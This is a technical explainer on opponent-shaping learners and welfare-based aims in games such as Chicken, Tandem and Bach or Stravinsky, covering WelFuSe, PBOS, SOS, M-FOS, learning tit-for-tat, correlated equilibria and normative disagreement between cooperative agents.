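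The follower's reply $y^*(x)$ still maximises Y's own payoff, whatever X's aim is, so X's concern for Y changes what X wants but not what X expects Y to do. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, all three aims still lead to mutual defection. Y defects whatever X does, so cooperating would leave X with −3 and Y with 0. Defecting gives both −2, which is better for X, better for the worse-off player and more equal.

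### Chicken, Bach or Stravinsky, and the Eagle Game

In Chicken, suppose an egalitarian X swerves with probability *p*. If *p* is below 0.99, Y swerves, so X gets 1 − *p* and Y gets *p* − 1. Y gets less than X, but its payoff rises as X swerves more often. If *p* is above 0.99, Y goes straight and X gets −1 or less. X therefore swerves 99% of the time, which is as often as it can without making Y go straight. Y does the same, so both play the mixed equilibrium and get −0.01 each.

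The fairness function leads to the same strategy. As long as Y swerves, the two payoffs add up to zero, so raising the worse payoff shrinks the gap between them.

Both drivers would do better if they always swerved, which gives 0 each. An egalitarian leader can't choose this, because it expects the other driver to respond by going straight. Each driver loses only 0.01 by this in the original game, but in Baby Chicken, where a crash gives −3, two egalitarian drivers swerve two-thirds of the time and get −1/3 each.

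The egalitarian aim fails in Bach or Stravinsky. If X commits to Bach, the friends get 2 and 1, and if X commits to Stravinsky, they get 1 and 2. The worse-off friend gets 1 either way, so X has two equally good commitments. Y does too, and nothing makes them choose the same concert. If each breaks the tie in its own favour, they get 0, like two greedy leaders. If each tosses a coin, they meet half the time and average 0.75 each.

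The fairness aim has no such tie. If X chooses Bach with probability 2/3, Y is indifferent between the concerts. If Y then chooses Stravinsky, X gets 1/3 and Y gets 2/3. This gap of 1/3 is the smallest X can achieve with any commitment. Y makes the same calculation with the concerts swapped, so they play the mixed equilibrium and each gets 2/3.

This outcome gives both friends the same payoff, but it isn't attractive, because each would get 1 even in the pure equilibrium they like less. They would also do better if each tossed a coin, although that isn't an equilibrium.

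In the Eagle Game the ranking of the two aims is reversed. Mutual cooperation gives X 4 and Y 1, while mutual defection gives X 2 and Y 3. The worse-off player gets more from mutual defection, so two egalitarian leaders both defect and reach that equilibrium. An X that aims for fairness also defects, because a gap of 1 is the smallest it can achieve. But Y can remove the gap by mixing its two actions evenly. Both players then get 0 on average whichever action X chooses, which is worse for both than mutual defection.

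That pair of strategies isn't a Nash equilibrium either, because Y could get 3 by defecting every time. The name "welfare equilibrium" is therefore a little misleading, because each strategy is optimal for its leader's aim against a selfish follower but not necessarily a best response to the other strategy.

The table shows what two leaders get when they have the same aim. Levi and colleagues report many of these outcomes, and the others, including the whole Cournot duopoly row, follow from the same calculation.

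| Game | Both greedy | Both egalitarian | Both fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | −100, −100 | −0.01, −0.01 | −0.01, −0.01 |
| Baby Chicken | −3, −3 | −1/3, −1/3 | −1/3, −1/3 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 0, 0 | depends on ties | 2/3, 2/3 |
| Eagle Game | −4, −1 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Ultimatum Game | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Tandem | −30, −30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Cournot duopoly | 0, 0 | 16, 16 | depends on ties |

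In the duopoly, an egalitarian firm produces 4 units, because the follower then also produces 4 and each earns 16. At any other quantity, at least one firm earns less than 16. Two egalitarian firms therefore reach the market's ordinary equilibrium. A firm that cares only about equal profits would be indifferent between producing 4 units and producing 12, even though 12 units drives the margin to zero and both firms earn nothing.

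Levi and colleagues say they know of no single welfare function that leads to a desirable equilibrium in every game. They support this with examples but offer no theorem about which function suits which kind of game.

### When is greed a bad choice?

A selfish player might still wonder why it should adopt any aim except its own payoff. Levi and colleagues answer with the Tandem game. Both players first choose a welfare function and then play the strategy that it recommends. The payoffs, with X's first, are:

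| | Y greedy | Y egalitarian | Y fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X greedy** | −30, −30 | −6.24, −11.24 | −6.24, −11.24 |
| **X egalitarian** | −11.24, −6.24 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **X fair** | −11.24, −6.24 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A greedy rider pedals with the maximum force of 3, while an egalitarian or fair rider pedals with 0.5. If Y is greedy, X gets −11.24 with the egalitarian aim and −30 with the greedy aim. If Y is egalitarian or fair, X gets 0 with the egalitarian aim and −6.24 with the greedy aim. The greedy aim is strictly dominated because it gives X a lower payoff whichever aim Y has, so a rider who cares only about its own payoff has a reason to choose another aim.

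The result doesn't depend on the arbitrary limit of 3. If the maximum force is *b*, X gains 3(*b* − 0.5)² by switching from greedy to egalitarian when Y is greedy, and (*b* − 0.5)² when Y is egalitarian. Both gains are positive for every *b* above 0.5.

Chicken gives a weaker result. Levi and colleagues don't print the corresponding table, but it is easy to calculate:

| | Y greedy | Y egalitarian |
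|---|---|---|
| **X greedy** | −100, −100 | −0.01, −1.99 |
| **X egalitarian** | −1.99, −0.01 | −0.01, −0.01 |

Against a greedy driver, X does far better with the egalitarian aim. An egalitarian driver swerves exactly 99% of the time, so X gets −0.01 against it whatever X does. The greedy aim is therefore only weakly dominated, meaning it is never better and sometimes worse. The same is true of greed and fairness in Bach or Stravinsky, because fairness also leads to the mixed equilibrium there.

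A little caution makes the dominance strict. If egalitarian drivers swerve with probability 0.989, the value that Levi and colleagues found on their grid, a greedy driver gets −0.111 against them, while another egalitarian driver gets −0.011.

These tables include only players who have already committed. Adding a follower reverses the ranking, since by definition no commitment earns more against a follower than the greedy one. In Chicken, a greedy driver gets 1 from a follower, while an egalitarian driver gets at most 0.01. In Tandem, the figures are 5 and 0. If every other rider were either a follower or egalitarian, a greedy rider would earn more than an egalitarian one when the share of followers, *f*, was above about 56%, because 5*f* then exceeds 6.25(1 − *f*). A player who doesn't know which kind of opponent it faces can't choose an aim from the tables alone.

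### The units problem

The egalitarian and fairness functions compare one player's payoff with the other's, so they depend on how each player's payoffs are measured. Adding a constant to one player's payoffs doesn't change what a greedy leader does, but it can change which player counts as worse off.

In the Eagle Game, adding 2 to each of Y's payoffs moves two egalitarian leaders from Y's favourite equilibrium to X's, although the game is strategically the same. Mutual cooperation now gives X 4 and Y 3, and mutual defection gives X 2 and Y 5. The worse-off player gets 3 under mutual cooperation but only 2 under mutual defection, so both leaders cooperate.

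Levi and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest measuring each payoff from what the player would expect as a leader. X's shifted payoff is its payoff minus its Stackelberg baseline:

$$\pi^x(x, y) = R^x(x, y) - R^x(x^*, y^*(x^*))$$

This removes the effect of added constants. To remove the effect of multiplication too, they divide by the size of X's arrogance penalty:

$$\bar{\pi}^x(x, y) = \frac{\pi^x(x, y)}{|R^x(x^*, y^*(x^*)) - R^x(x^*, y^*)|}$$

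Y's versions have the roles swapped, and a normalised egalitarian leader maximises the smaller of the two resulting numbers.

In the Eagle Game the baselines are 4 and 3 and the penalties are 8 and 4, which gives:

| | Original payoffs | Shifted | Shifted and scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4, 1 | 0, −2 | 0, −0.5 |
| Both defect | 2, 3 | −2, 0 | −0.25, 0 |

If payoffs are only shifted, the worse-off player gets −2 in both equilibria, so the egalitarian leaders face the same kind of tie as in Bach or Stravinsky. If payoffs are also scaled, the leaders choose mutual defection, whatever units the players started with. But this choice depends on the penalties, which measure how badly two greedy leaders would fail. It isn't clear why X's claim should be weaker because X would lose more in a collision. Levi and colleagues value this normalisation for its invariance and don't argue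 that it is fair.

The scaled version also needs more computation, because a player has to work out both Stackelberg strategies and both best responses before it can evaluate its own aim. Levi and colleagues say this would limit its use while learning online, though a player might do the calculation beforehand. The formula fails if a penalty is zero, so they propose it only for non-coincidental games. It can't help in Bach or Stravinsky, because the friends have equal baselines and equal penalties, so the tie remains after scaling.

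For coincidental games, Levi and colleagues state that the shifted egalitarian aim always recovers the Stackelberg strategies. This is true when the game has a shared Stackelberg-point, where both players get their baselines, but not in the Awkward Game, which is coincidental only because of ties. There, an X with this aim cooperates with probability 0.27 instead of 0.6, and Y with probability 0.73 instead of 0.75. Both players benefit, getting about 2.52 and 3.47, compared with 2.5 and 2.6 for two ordinary leaders, although the new pair of strategies isn't an equilibrium.

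### Choosing the aim by experience

Since the best aim depends on both the game and the opponent, Levi and colleagues let an algorithm find it by trial. They treat the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it has to discover. Their algorithm, Welfare Function Search (WelFuSe), works on top of an opponent-shaping algorithm such as exact LOLA:

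1. WelFuSe starts a batch of parallel runs and gives each run a welfare function at random from a fixed menu.
2. In every run, the inner algorithm learns for a set number of steps. It climbs the gradient of the assigned welfare function instead of its own payoff, while still predicting that the opponent will pursue its own payoff.
3. WelFuSe records the player's *own* final payoff in each run, whatever the aim was.
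4. All players' strategies return to fresh starting values.
5. For each run in the next episode, WelFuSe picks one recorded result at random for each welfare function and assigns the function whose result was highest.

The fifth step is a simple form of posterior sampling. In the usual version, an algorithm draws a plausible value for each option, given the evidence so far, and chooses the option with the highest draw. It tries options that look bad less often, but still tries uncertain ones sometimes. WelFuSe draws from the raw results of the last episode instead.

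The selection is entirely selfish. WelFuSe adopts an egalitarian aim only if players with that aim end up with more for themselves.

Levi and colleagues tested WelFuSe in Chicken with the three functions above. The inner algorithm was exact LOLA with a look-ahead rate of 25, the rate at which exact LOLA crashed against its copy. They used 3 episodes of 1,000 steps, a batch of 100 runs, and 5 random seeds. Against naive learners, WelFuSe quickly dropped the egalitarian and fairness functions and did as well as exact LOLA, which gets the leader's best payoff. In self-play, where each copy kept its own record of what worked, WelFuSe dropped the greedy function and settled on a mixture of the other two. They describe this outcome as maximally fair and egalitarian, and conclude that WelFuSe "has solved the chicken catastrophe".

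A short calculation makes it plausible that three episodes were enough. Suppose that the inner algorithm finds the exact commitments, with the cautious 0.989 for the two unselfish aims. A greedy run then ends with −100 if the other driver is greedy and −0.111 if not, while an unselfish run ends with −2.089 or −0.011 in the same two cases. At first, a third of the runs are greedy. WelFuSe keeps the greedy aim only if the greedy result it draws came from a run against an unselfish driver and both unselfish results came from runs against greedy drivers. The chance of this is 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, so the greedy share falls to about 7%. One episode later it is about 0.5%, less than one run in the batch. The egalitarian and fairness functions lead to the same strategy in Chicken, so neither has an advantage under WelFuSe, which fits the mixture it found.

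### What WelFuSe leaves unsolved

WelFuSe needs some collisions to learn from. In its first episode of self-play, two greedy drivers meet in about one run in nine. These collisions are harmless in a simulation, but a player who meets a real opponent only once can't reset both strategies and try again. Levi and colleagues assume that players can rehearse with such resets, as in M-FOS. The inner algorithm also needs the opponent's payoffs to predict how the opponent learns and to compute the unselfish scores.

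WelFuSe's sampling could lead it to choose the wrong aim in a mixed population. Suppose that 90% of the opponents are followers and 10% are committed to going straight. A greedy driver then averages −9.1, whereas an egalitarian driver averages about −0.2 if the followers respond with the equilibrium mixture. But WelFuSe compares single results drawn at random, and the greedy result is 1 nine times out of ten, which is higher than anything the other aims can produce. WelFuSe would therefore choose the greedy aim in about 90% of its runs. Comparing average payoffs would avoid this mistake. The published experiments didn't expose it because each used only one kind of opponent.

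The fixed menu also limits WelFuSe. Against a driver who is certain to go straight, the best reply is to swerve every time and get −1. No function on the menu leads to that commitment, and the two unselfish ones give −1.99. An altruistic function, which scores an outcome by the *other* player's payoff, would lead to it. Two altruistic drivers would both always swerve and get 0 each, slightly more than two egalitarian ones. In Bach or Stravinsky, though, two altruists would each go to the other's favourite concert and get 0. A longer menu gives WelFuSe more chances to find a good aim, but someone has to think of the options, and each one uses up runs.

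The experiment covers only one game, one inner algorithm and two kinds of opponent. Levi and colleagues say WelFuSe can work with any reasonable inner algorithm, but they tested only exact LOLA. They also didn't run WelFuSe in the Eagle Game or in Bach or Stravinsky, where the choice between the unselfish aims matters.

### Related methods since 2024

Nobody appears to have replicated the WelFuSe experiment, and the 2026 tournament by Lee and colleagues didn't include the algorithm. But other researchers have built learners with partly unselfish aims.

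Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, replace the menu with an adjustable weight. X maximises

$$R^x + c_x R^y$$

where a positive $c_x$ means goodwill towards Y and a negative one means hostility. Y has its own weight, $c_y$. The algorithm, PBOS, updates the strategies with SOS, the compromise between LOLA and LookAhead. Meanwhile it adjusts each weight slowly, using an estimate of how the other player's weight has tended to move with its own. If goodwill meets with goodwill, both weights can rise.

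In the Tandem game, both weights settled at about 1, so each rider maximised the total payoff. The forces then add up to 0.5, and each rider gets about 0.25, more than the 0 that two egalitarian leaders get. A welfare equilibrium can't produce this improvement. Against a selfish follower the two payoffs always add up to 0, so a leader who wanted the highest total would have no reason to prefer one force to another. PBOS does better because it drops the assumption that the other rider replies selfishly.

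This makes PBOS vulnerable to exploitation. When both riders pedal with 0.25, either one could double its payoff to 0.5 by pedalling with 0.75 instead, so the outcome isn't an equilibrium. When Qiao and colleagues paired PBOS with LOLA in Tandem, LOLA exploited PBOS's cooperation. PBOS also needs the other player's payoffs and gradients, and its estimate of reciprocity is useless against a player whose weight never changes.

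Qiao and colleagues tested a non-coincidental game closely related to Conitzer's game with Up and Down, though they didn't test Chicken or Bach or Stravinsky. Over 100 runs of that game, PBOS reached payoffs of 3 and 2, while LOLA, SOS and CGD stayed near the only equilibrium, where the payoffs are 2 and 1. In the Ultimatum Game, PBOS split the $10 into about $5.66 and $4.33, compared with roughly $7 and $3 for LOLA.

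In the tournament, Reciprocator, whose reward depends partly on the other player's payoffs, had the highest average score in Chicken (1.56) and the lowest in the Stag Hunt (2.76, against 3.67 for the winner). This fits the view that the best aim depends on the game, but the evidence is thin. The naive learner was only 0.03 behind in Chicken, and Reciprocator dropped to third place when Lee and colleagues left SHAPER out.

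When DUOS trains against its copy, it is credited with the average of both payoffs. In this milder Chicken, where mutual swerving gives 3 each, two egalitarian leaders would swerve half the time and get 2 each. Two DUOS players averaged 2.92, and when Lee and colleagues trained a version on Chicken purely in self-play, both players always swerved within 12 matches. An egalitarian leader never tries always swerving, because it expects the other driver to respond by going straight.

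## What else can keep two leaders from colliding?

Other remedies leave the leader's aim alone and change how it learns, or give both players something to coordinate on.

### Shaping less near an equilibrium

Letcher and colleagues designed Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) because LOLA riders in the Tandem game leave good equilibria. LookAhead, which lacks LOLA's shaping term, doesn't have this problem. SOS multiplies the shaping term by a number *s* between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every step.

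Let *z* be the list of both players' strategies, *u* the list of their LookAhead gradients and *v* the list of their shaping terms. The update is

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + a\,(u + s\,v)$$

With *s* = 0 this is LookAhead, and with *s* = 1 it is Taylor LOLA. SOS uses the largest *s* that respects two limits:

$$s \le \frac{c\,\lVert u \rVert^2}{|u \cdot v|} \;\text{ if } u \cdot v < 0, \qquad s \le \lVert g \rVert^2 \;\text{ if } \lVert g \rVert < d$$

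Here *g* is the list of naive gradients, and *c* and *d* are constants between 0 and 1. The first limit applies when shaping opposes LookAhead, and keeps the combined step in broadly the same direction as LookAhead. The second shrinks shaping toward zero as the naive gradients approach zero.

In Tandem with *a* = 0.1, two Taylor LOLA riders settle at a total force of 4/3. At that point, LookAhead would lower each rider's force by 0.53, and the shaping term would raise it by the same amount. With *c* = 0.5, the first limit halves the shaping term, so SOS riders ease off and move towards the equilibria, where the forces add up to 1. Over 300 runs, Letcher and colleagues found an average payoff of 0 for SOS and −4/9 for LOLA. SOS still learned tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma about as well as LOLA did.

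Letcher and colleagues prove that SOS converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough and *a* is small enough. They also prove that SOS can come to rest only where both naive gradients are zero, and that from random starting points it almost never settles on a strict saddle, a point from which some small disturbances grow. The convergence proof requires an invertible matrix of second derivatives. Tandem doesn't meet this condition because its equilibria form a line, so the good result there is experimental and doesn't follow from the theorem.

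SOS's convergence guarantee doesn't help in Chicken. Both naive gradients are zero only at the mixed equilibrium, which is a strict saddle, so SOS has no stable fixed point to converge to.

SOS can make the same mistake as LOLA. Suppose both drivers store their strategies as log-odds, go straight half the time and use a look-ahead rate of 0.5. Leaving out a common factor of one quarter, each driver's naive gradient is −49, the correction for the other's predicted move is +153 and the shaping term is +159. LookAhead and shaping both favour going straight, so neither limit applies and SOS takes the full LOLA step, which is large enough to make both drivers almost certain to go straight. This calculation doesn't come from a paper, but it fits the crash that *COLA* reported for SOS at this rate.

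SOS also needs the other player's payoffs and current strategy. *COLA* criticises SOS for correcting LOLA's behaviour but not its false assumption that a copy is a naive learner.

### Training against copies

A leader trained only against followers has had no incentive to give way. Lu and colleagues therefore also train M-FOS by meta-self-play, in which two M-FOS learners train against each other.

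Each learner begins by facing only naive opponents, because starting with two untrained learners would make the result depend heavily on their random starting points. The chance of meeting a naive opponent then falls from 1 to 0, slowly enough for the learner to stay close to optimal against the current mix of opponents. The idea comes from Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection, in which players start with a shared guess about how others behave and revise it repeatedly.

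These are the average payoffs in self-play:

| | Chicken | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 0.00 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −85.96 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS | −0.01 | −1.01 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the M-FOS learners mostly learned tit-for-tat. In Chicken, they crashed about once in 10,000 rounds. The mixed equilibrium would produce this rate, but so would two learners that settled into different roles after a few early crashes. Lu and colleagues don't say which happened. Naive learners did just as well in Chicken, so M-FOS's only achievement there is avoiding LOLA's failure.

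It is also unclear whether one trained M-FOS learner can both lead followers and avoid colliding with copies of itself. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately for each pairing, so the learner that scored 0.97 against a naive driver may not be the one that scored −0.01 in self-play. DUOS did both, but its training rewarded each copy with the average of the two copies' payoffs.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) presents M-FOS, including its tit-for-tat result, as a demonstration of robust shaping. That description is generous, because the two learners had trained together, and learners from separate training runs might have settled on different conventions.

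Timing made a large difference when M-FOS played LOLA in Chicken. M-FOS got −0.94 and LOLA got 0.87. LOLA tends to go straight after a single update, while M-FOS has to start with a random strategy, so LOLA has already committed to leading by the time M-FOS can respond. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its opening strategy too, M-FOS got 0.5 and LOLA got −1.5.

### Agreeing on a goal and punishing deviations

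Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, look for a "learning equilibrium", a pair of learning algorithms such that neither of the people deploying them would gain by deploying a different one. In their proposal, learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), both learners maximise an agreed welfare function and punish a partner that appears to be doing something else. In the experiments, the welfare function is the sum of the two payoffs.

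Detecting a deviation is difficult because L-TFT sees only the partner's actions, and even a cooperative learner sometimes acts at random to explore. L-TFT therefore fits two models to those actions. One assumes the partner is learning to maximise the agreed welfare function, with an unknown amount of exploration. The other is flexible enough to fit any behaviour. If the flexible model fits clearly better at the end of an episode, L-TFT spends the next episode trying to minimise the partner's payoff. It also announces the punishment so the partner doesn't mistake it for a defection and retaliate.

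In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, two L-TFT learners converged to cooperation. Clifton and Riché then built an exploiter that runs L-TFT's test on its own behaviour and defects whenever it expects to go unpunished. In the long run the exploiter cooperated too, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players' payoffs ended within 0.03 of −1, the payoff from mutual cooperation.

L-TFT is more vulnerable over shorter periods. After 4,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an exploiter given the test's degree of leniency had averaged −0.98, and L-TFT had averaged −1.41. Two L-TFT learners with the same lenient test averaged −1.11 each. The exploiter's gain of 0.13 is small given standard errors of up to 0.1, but L-TFT's loss of 0.30 is less likely to be noise.

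A stricter test deters exploiters better. An exploiter that expected the lenient test but met the strictest one got −1.81, while L-TFT got −0.91. But two learners with the strictest test got only −1.28 and −1.20, probably because they sometimes punished each other for innocent exploration.

Clifton and Riché didn't test L-TFT in Chicken, where it would face two further problems. The payoffs add up to 0 unless the drivers crash, so maximising the sum doesn't determine who should swerve. Each driver could aim for the outcome where the other swerves, and if they crashed, both would still have been following the agreed welfare function.

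The other problem is that punishing can hurt the punisher. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who punishes a defector by defecting gets −2 instead of −3. In Chicken, a player who punishes a driver for going straight must go straight too, and gets 99 less than by swerving.

### A shared random signal

A coin toss that both players can see would settle who gives way. This is an example of a correlated equilibrium, in which neither player gains by disobeying its own signal if the other obeys. The idea is due to Robert Aumann (1974), and in its general form the signals can be private: a device draws a pair of actions at random and tells each player only its own part. Let $\mu(i, j)$ be the probability that the device recommends *i* to X and *j* to Y. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if, for every recommendation *i* and every alternative *i*′,

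$$\sum_j \mu(i, j)\,\big[R^x(i, j) - R^x(i', j)\big] \ge 0$$

and the same holds for Y. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the two recommendations are independent, so that hearing one reveals nothing about the other.

In Bach or Stravinsky, the friends could flip a coin and both go to Bach on heads and to Stravinsky on tails. Each then averages 1.5, as they would by taking turns. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, since going to the other concert alone gives 0.

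In Chicken, X could go straight on heads and Y on tails, with the other swerving. Each driver then averages 0. A driver meant to swerve would get −100 instead of −1 by going straight, and a driver meant to go straight would get 0 instead of 1 by swerving.

The table gives each player's average payoff. The last row is the milder Chicken from the 2026 tournament, where mutual swerving gives 3 each:

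| Game | Two greedy leaders | Mixed equilibrium | Shared coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach or Stravinsky | 0 | 2/3 | 1.5 |
| Chicken | −100 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Baby Chicken | −3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Tournament Chicken | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |

Private recommendations can do better than a public coin. In the tournament's version, suppose the device chooses with equal probability between "both swerve", "only X swerves" and "only Y swerves". A driver told to swerve doesn't know whether the other will swerve too. Obeying gives 3 or 1 with equal chance, and disobeying gives 4 or 0, so both average 2 and the driver has no reason to disobey. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so obeying is better. Each driver now averages 8/3, or about 2.67. In the original Chicken this wouldn't help, because a public coin already gives the drivers an average of 0 each, and they can't both do better than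 that.

The coin works only if both players see the same toss and read it the same way. In Chicken they also need different labels, because two identical copies can't follow a rule like "X goes straight on heads" if they can't tell which of them is X. In a repeated game, taking turns can replace the coin.

Each player must also expect the other to obey. A driver who obeys the coin averages −50.5 against one who always goes straight. In Bach or Stravinsky, a friend who always goes to their own favourite averages only 1 if the other obeys the coin. As with taking turns, though, insisting is worthwhile if the other gives in. The coin therefore lets the players choose an equilibrium, but each still has a reason to lead against anyone willing to follow.

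### When the players' ideas of fairness differ

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, point out that a fair coin is an easy choice in symmetric games. Every welfare function that treats the players impartially recommends it. They then give a lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky where this agreement disappears:

| | Y chooses Bach | Y chooses Stravinsky |
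|---|---|---|
| **X chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **X chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the larger total (5 against 4). Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more (2 against 1). Tossing a coin gives 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of the payoffs. If X's designer wants the largest total and Y's designer cares most about the worse-off player, X goes to Bach, Y goes to Stravinsky, and both get 0, just as they would if both designers had been greedy.

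This objection also applies to the welfare equilibria of Levi and colleagues. In their Eagle Game, adding 2 to Y's payoffs changes which action egalitarian leaders choose. If X uses the adjusted scale and Y uses the original one, X cooperates and Y defects. On the original scale they get −4 and −1, the same payoffs as two greedy leaders, even though both are egalitarian.

Stastny and colleagues tested learning algorithms in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game and two asymmetric games. The asymmetric games were a repeated version of the lopsided game above and a modified Coin Game, in which the players can pick up a cooperation coin together or one of them can pick up a disagreement coin alone. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the largest total payoff but favours one player. A welfare function that penalises inequality lets the other player take a disagreement coin now and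 then.

They used LOLA and amTFT, a form of tit-for-tat that cooperates according to a chosen welfare function and punishes defection. They compared players trained together with players trained separately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, separately trained players typically still cooperated. In the asymmetric games, they did slightly worse if they had the same welfare function and generally much worse if they had different ones. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, but separate runs in the lopsided game settled on different equilibria, so players from different runs often failed to coordinate.

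Their remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can switch between welfare functions. The adaptive version of amTFT starts with one function from a set of acceptable ones. If the partner seems to be following a different function, it picks again from the set. It punishes only behaviour that it can't explain this way.

The table shows the results for the modified Coin Game. A score of 1 means the best outcome by at least one of the welfare functions, and 0 means a complete failure to cooperate:

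| | Column: total only | Column: less inequality only | Column: accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: total only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Row: less inequality only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Row: accepts both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Different welfare functions cause a severe failure in one arrangement (0.12) but not in the reverse one (0.92), probably because they clash only when each player has the function that favours itself. The disadvantaged player then takes disagreement coins as fair compensation, and its partner punishes this as defection. If the functions are swapped, neither player claims compensation. When the functions do clash, one adaptive player raises the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player adapts.

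Adaptability has a price, as Stastny and colleagues recognise. A player who accepts either welfare function ends up following the one that a stubborn partner insists on. We can see the consequence by treating the choice between insisting and adapting as a game of its own. Suppose that two adaptive players in the lopsided game are equally likely to settle on either concert, and ignore the rounds they lose on the way:

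| | Y insists on Stravinsky | Y adapts |
|---|---|---|
| **X insists on Bach** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **X adapts** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Like the choice between learning and leading, this is a non-coincidental game with the same structure as Chicken. If two designers each expect the other to adapt, both will build players that insist, and both players will get 0. A rule for settling such disagreements could prevent that outcome, but both designers would have to adopt the same rule before their players meet. Stastny and colleagues call such a rule a higher-order norm.
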